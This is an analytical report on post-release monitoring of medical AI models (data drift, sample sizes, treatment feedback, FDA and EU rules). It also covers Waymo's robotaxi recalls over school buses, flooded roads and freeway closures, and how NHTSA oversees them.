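Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used the pandemic to compare these methods. They had 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, from before and after COVID-19 arrived, and a network that looked for 14 findings. To monitor the inputs, a second network compressed each X-ray into a short list of numbers. To monitor the outputs, they used the first network's 14 scores. A statistical test then compared new X-rays with old ones, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

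$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x′ are two old X-rays, y and y′ are two new ones, and k is large when two X-rays have similar numbers. If nothing has changed, an old X-ray resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is zero. If the new X-rays form a different group, the last term shrinks and the result rises.

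The network's AUC stayed almost flat through the first wave of COVID-19, while the combined test of inputs and outputs detected the change after a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that performance figures alone are a poor way to detect drift. They are right, but a hospital mainly wants to know whether the model has become less accurate, and by AUC it hadn't. An alarm from the combined test is best treated as a reason to check some diagnoses, as Kore and colleagues also propose.

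However, the flat AUC was an average over 14 findings. If the AUC for one finding fell by 0.14 and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.01. When Kore and colleagues simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, and the change was more likely to show up in the scores for individual diseases. A hospital should therefore track the model's performance on each important disease separately.

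The drift test had weaknesses of its own. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it didn't detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The test also needed a lot of data. With 4,000 X-rays in each group, it detected a 40% increase in men, but with 500 it never came close to detecting one. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

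A newer chest X-ray study, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, examines what to do when monitors disagree. For example, a new image-compression setting might change every X-ray without affecting the diagnosis. Before a hospital switches a model off in response to an alarm, it should ask whether the change is detectable, whether it is relevant to the model's task, and whether it is harmful.

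If the diagnosis arrives late, the hospital can use an earlier event instead. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will survive 30 days. The hospital can check after five days how well the scores have predicted survival so far, and treat a drop as an early warning. This works only as long as early and later deaths have similar causes.

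### How many cases a check needs

Eventually somebody has to compare the model's answers with correct diagnoses. Suppose a model had a sensitivity of 90% at release and a hospital wants to know if it has fallen to 80%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The number of confirmed cases it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^{2} = \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.3 + 0.842\times 0.4}{0.1}\right)^{2} \approx 69$$

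where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ is the lower one. The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 69 cases, one would expect about 7 misses if the model is still working as before and 14 if it has got worse, which is just enough of a difference.

If 1% of patients have the disease, finding 69 cases requires verifying the diagnoses of about 6,900 patients. Checking only flagged patients would take much less work but, as in eye screening, can't reveal missed cases. With a specificity of 90%, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would lower the share of flags that are correct only from 8.3% to 7.5%, and the same drop could occur if the disease became slightly rarer.

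Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% requires about 250 cases, or 25,000 patients at the same prevalence. The Indian eye-screening programme found about eight severe cases in a typical quarterly sample, so it would need more than two years to collect 69. Sepsis cases accumulate faster. The revised Epic model finds 60% of cases at the thresholds in the table, and detecting a fall to 50% takes about 150 cases, which Michigan's hospital sees in roughly two weeks.

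Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If a hospital tests one model every month and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing is wrong. With 20 models, it should expect about 12 false alarms a year. Lowering the rate to 1% would reduce this to two or three, but each test would then need about 107 cases instead of 69. Staff who investigate a dozen false alarms a year may start to ignore the monitoring system, just as nurses come to ignore sepsis alerts.

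### When treatment hides the outcome

All these calculations assume that the hospital can find out who would have become ill without treatment. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted illness, the correct alert looks like a false alarm.

The test at the start of this report flagged 180 of 1,000 patients and found 90 of the 100 who were ill. Suppose instead that those 100 people are about to become ill, and that prompt treatment saves 60 of the 90 whom the model flags:

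| | What the model can predict | What the hospital's records show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who become ill after a flag | 90 | 30 |
| Patients who become ill without a flag | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| Share of flags that were right | 50% | 17% |

An excellent model looks mediocre in these records, and its measured performance gets worse as it saves more patients. A hospital that trusted these figures might switch the model off. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, showed the same effect by simulating extra treatment on a published model. The model's measured AUC fell as treatment became more common and more effective, although its predictions had not changed.

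They propose to correct the figures by estimating how many illnesses the alerts prevented. If D means that a patient becomes ill and A means that the model raised an alert, the corrected share of right alerts is

$$P(D\mid A) - \frac{CE}{P(A)}$$

where CE is the change in the illness rate that the model caused. In the example, the rate fell from 10% to 4%, so CE is −0.06. The observed share is 0.17 and the model flagged 18% of patients, so the corrected share is 0.17 + 0.06/0.18, or 50%, which is right.

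CE is hard to estimate because nobody observes what would have happened without the model. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment and the change in how many patients receive it. If doctors give the treatment mainly to the sickest patients, and the records don't fully capture how sick they are, the estimate will be wrong, and no test can rule this out. The method also works only for models that make one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet apply to a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes. So far, the evidence for the method comes from simulations.

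Withholding alerts from a random sample of patients would give a direct answer, but it would deny some patients a warning that might save them. A hospital can avoid this problem by running a new model silently before it goes live, so that its scores can't affect treatment, but this only measures the model as it was before release.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. The 2026 study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If a false alarm prompts both orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the case can be recorded as sepsis and the alert counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that sepsis rates had not changed since the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small.

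### What hospitals do in practice

Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis models without validating them on their own patients. They cite a national survey, published in 2025, in which about three in five of the hospitals that used predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data. Continued monitoring is probably less common, because it takes more work than a single check.

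Hospitals have been slow to replace the first Epic model, which also suggests too little monitoring. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organizations were still using the old one. Some of them may have had good local results, but a hospital that regularly compared the old model with doctors' own suspicions of sepsis would probably have had a strong reason to switch.

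### Rules after release

A missed diagnosis, unlike a robotaxi crash, may leave no trace, so regulators can't rely on hospitals to report every failure. In the European Union, manufacturers of medical devices already have to collect and review data about their products after sale. The EU's AI Act adds a duty to monitor high-risk AI systems throughout their life, including AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. For these devices, the duty was to start in August 2027, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 August 2028.

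In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and manufacturers normally need its permission for significant changes. In a predetermined change control plan, which is part of the original application, a manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A plan might, for example, let a company retrain a model every year as long as the new version finds at least as many cases as the old one in a fixed set of local records. This makes it easier to repair a model that has drifted, but someone still has to notice the drift.

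In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and when to respond to it. On 18 August 2026, it released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as software that drafts radiology reports. The paper's topics include risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper has no legal force, but the head of the FDA's digital health centre has said that the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

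The rules don't cover some decision-support tools because, according to the same article, the FDA doesn't count them as devices. Whether a tool counts depends partly on whether a professional can evaluate its output independently. A hospital may therefore be the only organization that checks an excluded tool.

For generative devices, the FDA is considering a competency assessment modelled on how hospitals judge doctors. Software that can answer any question can't be tested on every possible case, just as a doctor can't be tested on every possible patient. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages, benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The second stage matters more, since general-purpose models with high benchmark scores still invented diagnoses for missing images.

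The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at approval if manufacturers monitored their devices more closely afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Testing before approval can't answer every question about these devices because they can change after release, sometimes when another company updates the underlying model.

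The comment period ended on 19 October 2026 with more than 500 comments offering widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

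Accepting more uncertainty when approving a device makes sense only if monitoring can resolve it in a reasonable time. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, a promise to monitor means little unless someone pays to verify about 6,900 diagnoses, and updating the model in the meantime could make the earlier cases irrelevant. The FDA could make such approvals safer by requiring manufacturers to state beforehand how many verified cases they will collect, by what date, and what result would make them withdraw the device.

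## Waymo's school-bus and flooded-road recalls

In Austin, Texas, school-bus cameras recorded Waymo's robotaxis passing stopped buses both before and after the company updated its software to prevent this. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus usually doesn't hit anyone, so there is no crash to investigate. But the cameras on some buses make this failure easier to count than a missed case of sepsis.

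Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Children may be crossing in front of the bus, where an approaching driver can't see them.

### A release that changed how the cars treated buses

Waymo explained the cause in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, so the car drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was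 out.

According to Waymo, the older feature hadn't caused this behaviour until the predictions changed. Testing either part alone could easily have missed the problem. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests could easily have missed it too, because a car can pass a bus illegally without hitting anyone.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. An incident in Atlanta on the same day, possibly the same one, led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, after a local television station broadcast a video of it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week,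 the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

### The November update and the violations after it

In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that the cars were passing stopped buses more often, and traced the cause. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next regular release. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way.

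On 5 November, Waymo assured Austin ISD, the city's school district, that software updates were in place. In a letter later that month, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, 2025). Five had happened after Waymo's assurance. Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet, but that can't explain the 20th violation, which the district reported on 1 December.

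The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when children travel to and from school. Topka (2025), who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would comply, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to suspend service. It announced a recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car had received the software update. Because Waymo had already corrected the software remotely, the recall was a legal notice and no car had to return to a garage.

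Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But the recall report links only 12 citations to the faulty behaviour, all from before 15 November, while the district had already counted 19 violations in Austin alone. Waymo may not have received a citation for every violation. It may also have attributed some violations to other causes, which would have remained after it corrected this one.

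Waymo tested the new software on real buses. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's transport director says that in early December he provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed the test.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order them, examined a later violation. According to its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active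 signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

The November update had changed how the software weighs a stopped bus against the risk of blocking it, but couldn't protect against a person giving the car a wrong answer. Waymo could have made such errors less dangerous by requiring a second opinion before a car leaves a possible school bus.

Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, so Peña's comparison with human drivers has some basis. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025. Waymo's 19 violations equal about one in 350 of that number, so its cars did better than human drivers only if they made up more than one in 350 of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus. Nobody has published that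 share. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, the figure needed to check Peña's claim.

### Did the update work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that a query isn't a finding that the remedy failed. A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall.

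The query covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the 3,067 in the recall report. The two counts should match, because RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) describes the 2,895 as the affected vehicles that Waymo reported updating. Neither NHTSA nor Waymo appears to have explained the difference. Waymo may have corrected its first count, or NHTSA may have left out cars that no longer operate. The difference hardly matters for judging the remedy, because Waymo says it updated every affected car.

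That most incidents came after the update proves less than it seems to, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. Roughly 35 school weeks then passed before the query. With invented numbers of incidents, the comparison could look like this:

| | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
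| School weeks | 9 | 35 |
| Incidents | 20 | 30 |
| Incidents per school week | 2.2 | 0.9 |

Sixty percent of the incidents came after the update, although the weekly rate fell by more than half. The fleet grew during the year, so the rate per encounter with a bus would have fallen further. To judge the update, NHTSA needs the number of encounters before and after it. Bot Mutiny reports that the agency has marked even the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the rate per encounter.

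The published figures from Austin allow a rough test of the update. The district had counted 19 violations by 20 November and at least 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* (2026). Allowing for holidays, that is about five more in five school weeks, compared with the seven or eight expected at the old average of 1.5 a week. If the update had made no difference, there would still have been about a 24% chance of five or fewer violations. The figures therefore rule out a complete fix, but they can't show whether the update helped a little or not at all.

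NHTSA's "most" is also puzzling because far more of the Austin district's published violations came before the update than after it. Unless the district recorded many more violations in the spring, NHTSA must have learned of incidents that the schools haven't made public, perhaps from Waymo's answers to its questions.

The cars' behaviour probably improved later. The NTSB is investigating another Austin violation from 25 March 2026 (Talk 1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026), but Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). About 20 school weeks passed between March and the query. At the old rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in that time, so chance can't plausibly explain a count of zero. This assumes that Waymo's statement is complete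 and that the district still checks its videos as carefully as before. The improvement came too late for the November update to explain much of it.

It was possible to tell much sooner whether that update had worked. At 1.5 violations a week, the chance of two school weeks without any is e⁻³, or 5%, so two such weeks would have been reasonable evidence of an improvement. The violation reported on 1 December was an early sign that the problem remained.

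### The flooded road

The next recall concerned flooded roads, a hazard the software could detect. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep and slowed down, but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. A car can lose control in deep water or be carried away by moving water.

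Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, covering both generations of its driving system then in use. The affected software dates back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years without a flood exposing it. Two months before the incident, Waymo had advertised its new world model with a simulated flooded cul-de-sac, but simulating a hazard helps only if someone also checks that the car responds to it correctly.

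As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain on the day of the incident, using weather controls and new maps to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This didn't change how the cars respond to water. In May, NHTSA (2026) noted that the final remedy was still under development.

Waymo doesn't say why it chose this order, but speed is an obvious reason. A company can close roads on its map within hours, whereas new driving behaviour needs development and testing. The right behaviour is also hard to define. Cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface of muddy water, not the road beneath it, and stopping on a 40 mph road could cause a rear-end crash. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, H the harm from driving into deep water, and S the average harm from an unnecessary stop. Stopping is the better choice if

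$$pH > (1-p)S, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{S}{H+S}$$

If driving into deep water does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever the probability that the water is deep exceeds about 2%. It would then stop for many harmless puddles, each time risking a collision from behind. Estimating depth more accurately would reduce unnecessary stops, but developers would need examples of floods to train and test the system. Keeping cars off roads that may be flooded means they don't have to decide whether to stop.

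The restriction depends on accurate weather data and maps. A burst water main could flood a road on a dry day, and a car that drove there would still have the old behaviour.

Waymo's response to the flood is hard to reconcile with its response in Austin. It restricted its service on the same day as a single incident with an empty car, but refused to restrict it during school travel times after 19 incidents near school buses. A pause during those times, which cover more than eight hours a day and include both rush hours, would have lost Waymo far more business than avoiding a few roads in heavy rain. It would also have protected children while Waymo found out whether the update worked.

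### When the restriction ends

Restricting where cars drive protects against a fault only while the restriction is in force. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, and the company restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA (2026).

In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of a series of incidents in construction zones. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall because its cars could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, and said it was still working on the remedy. The June software evidently did not cover every kind of closure. Waymo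 reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

A second recall filed that day did follow a collision. A car had obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had again corrected the software before the recall, finishing the update on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet.

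### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars needed remote help at once. School Transportation News reports that hundreds of them stopped. Head Topics, a news aggregator, reports that Waymo shut down its service, that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and that the stalled cars delayed one emergency vehicle by 40 minutes.

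A remote-help system that works on ordinary days can fail in a power cut. Suppose, as an invented example, that a city has 500 cars, each needs help about once an hour, and an assistant takes one minute to answer each request. About eight assistants are busy on average, so a staff of 20 seems ample. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 500 cars ask for help at once, the last one waits 25 minutes. By then, the first cars may have reached another dark intersection and rejoined the queue. Stopped cars also block the ones behind them.

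Testing one car at a time at a dark intersection wouldn't reveal this, because a car might stop and request help, as its developers intended, and still contribute to a traffic jam. To test the whole service, Waymo would have to simulate the fleet, its assistants and the surrounding traffic together. It would also need a rule for what cars should do when nobody answers, such as pulling over before they reach the intersection.

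### Fewer injuries and a recurring fault

None of this contradicts Waymo's crash statistics. The company's own comparison and the one by the insurers' research body, IIHS, both give its cars a large advantage over human drivers:

| | Waymo's own figures | IIHS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they count | Crashes with a reported injury | Crashes |
| Waymo's miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
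| Human drivers' rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Reduction | 82% | 68% |
| 95% confidence interval (estimate) | 79% to 85% | 60% to 75% |

The intervals are calculated from the number of crashes each rate implies, about 182 for Waymo's figure and 64 for the IIHS one. They allow for chance in Waymo's crash count but treat the human rate as exact. Both reductions are still far too large to be due to chance. For rarer outcomes, Waymo claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). These percentages are less precise because they are based on fewer crashes.

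The choice of human benchmark creates more doubt than chance does. Waymo decides where and when its cars drive, and each restriction makes its miles easier. If the cars avoid flood-prone roads during storms, the benchmark should exclude people who drive there in storms. Otherwise, some of the reduction in crashes comes from avoiding bad conditions. Unreported human crashes would bias the comparison against Waymo. IIHS is independent of Waymo, so its figures are a useful check.

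The school-bus violations hardly affect any of these rates. In the nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, its cars drove about 18 million miles. At the rates in the table, they would have about 12 crashes with injuries over that distance, and human drivers would have about 68. Austin and Atlanta schools together reported about 25 violations that autumn, none of which caused a collision. Even if one illegal pass in 500 injured a child, 25 passes would add only 0.05 to the expected 12.

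A fleet can therefore prevent dozens of injuries and still put children at bus stops at unnecessary risk. The Independent reports that children were visible in seven of the Austin videos. A city can use the crash rate to decide whether to allow robotaxis at all, but that rate doesn't justify the company leaving a known fault in place.

Smaller faults recur in the same way. In Austin, 64 of Waymo's 83 parking citations involved tow-away zones, according to Digital Trends' *Waymo’s driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin*. Waymo reportedly plans a fleet of 20,000 cars, more than four times its size in November 2026. If each car kept making a given mistake at the same rate, the number of incidents would also more than quadruple.

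### How US monitoring works

NHTSA relies largely on finding defects in driving systems after companies put them on the road, and it doesn't approve the systems beforehand. Its Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA also receives complaints from the public and reads news reports. If it suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation and can demand records from the company.

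NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demanded video of every school-bus incident, an account of remote assistants' role, an explanation of the software's decisions, and details of all related tests and design changes. A company that doesn't answer fully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. If the company or NHTSA decides that a safety defect exists, the company must recall the product and provide a remedy. If the problem continues, NHTSA can then open a recall query.

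This system works best for crashes. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and Waymo reported that she had minor injuries. Head Topics reported that the car was traveling at around 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a place with so many children.

A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone may not trigger a mandatory report. The December request asked separately for video of incidents that were "not reportable" under the Standing General Order. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation, its file contained one news story and no complaints or manufacturer reports. By then, Waymo's monitoring had found a case, and Austin's buses were recording others. In a city where neither buses nor reporters had filmed the cars, NHTSA might not have learned of the problem until a car hit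 a child.

Complaints are also less useful for robotaxis than for ordinary cars. A driver whose brakes fail has good reason to complain, but many of Waymo's cars travel empty, and a passenger looking at a phone may not notice a stop arm. The same gaps exist for stalled cars that block ambulances, wrong answers from remote assistants, and cars that enter closed lanes without hitting anything.

Recalls also work less well for software than for faulty parts. Waymo can confirm that it has installed an update on every car, as a garage can with a new brake hose, but this doesn't show that the cars now stop for school buses. Waymo told reporters that it supports further discussion of how recalls should work for self-driving software, according to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

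It would be useful for NHTSA to require evidence from the road before it treats a software recall as complete. By the calculation used for miles without a death, 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses and no violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars illegally pass fewer than one bus in 1,000. If 200 cars each met one stopped bus every school day, they would reach that number in three weeks. Investigators would have to identify the encounters from the buses' cameras, because a car that doesn't recognize a school bus won't record the encounter.
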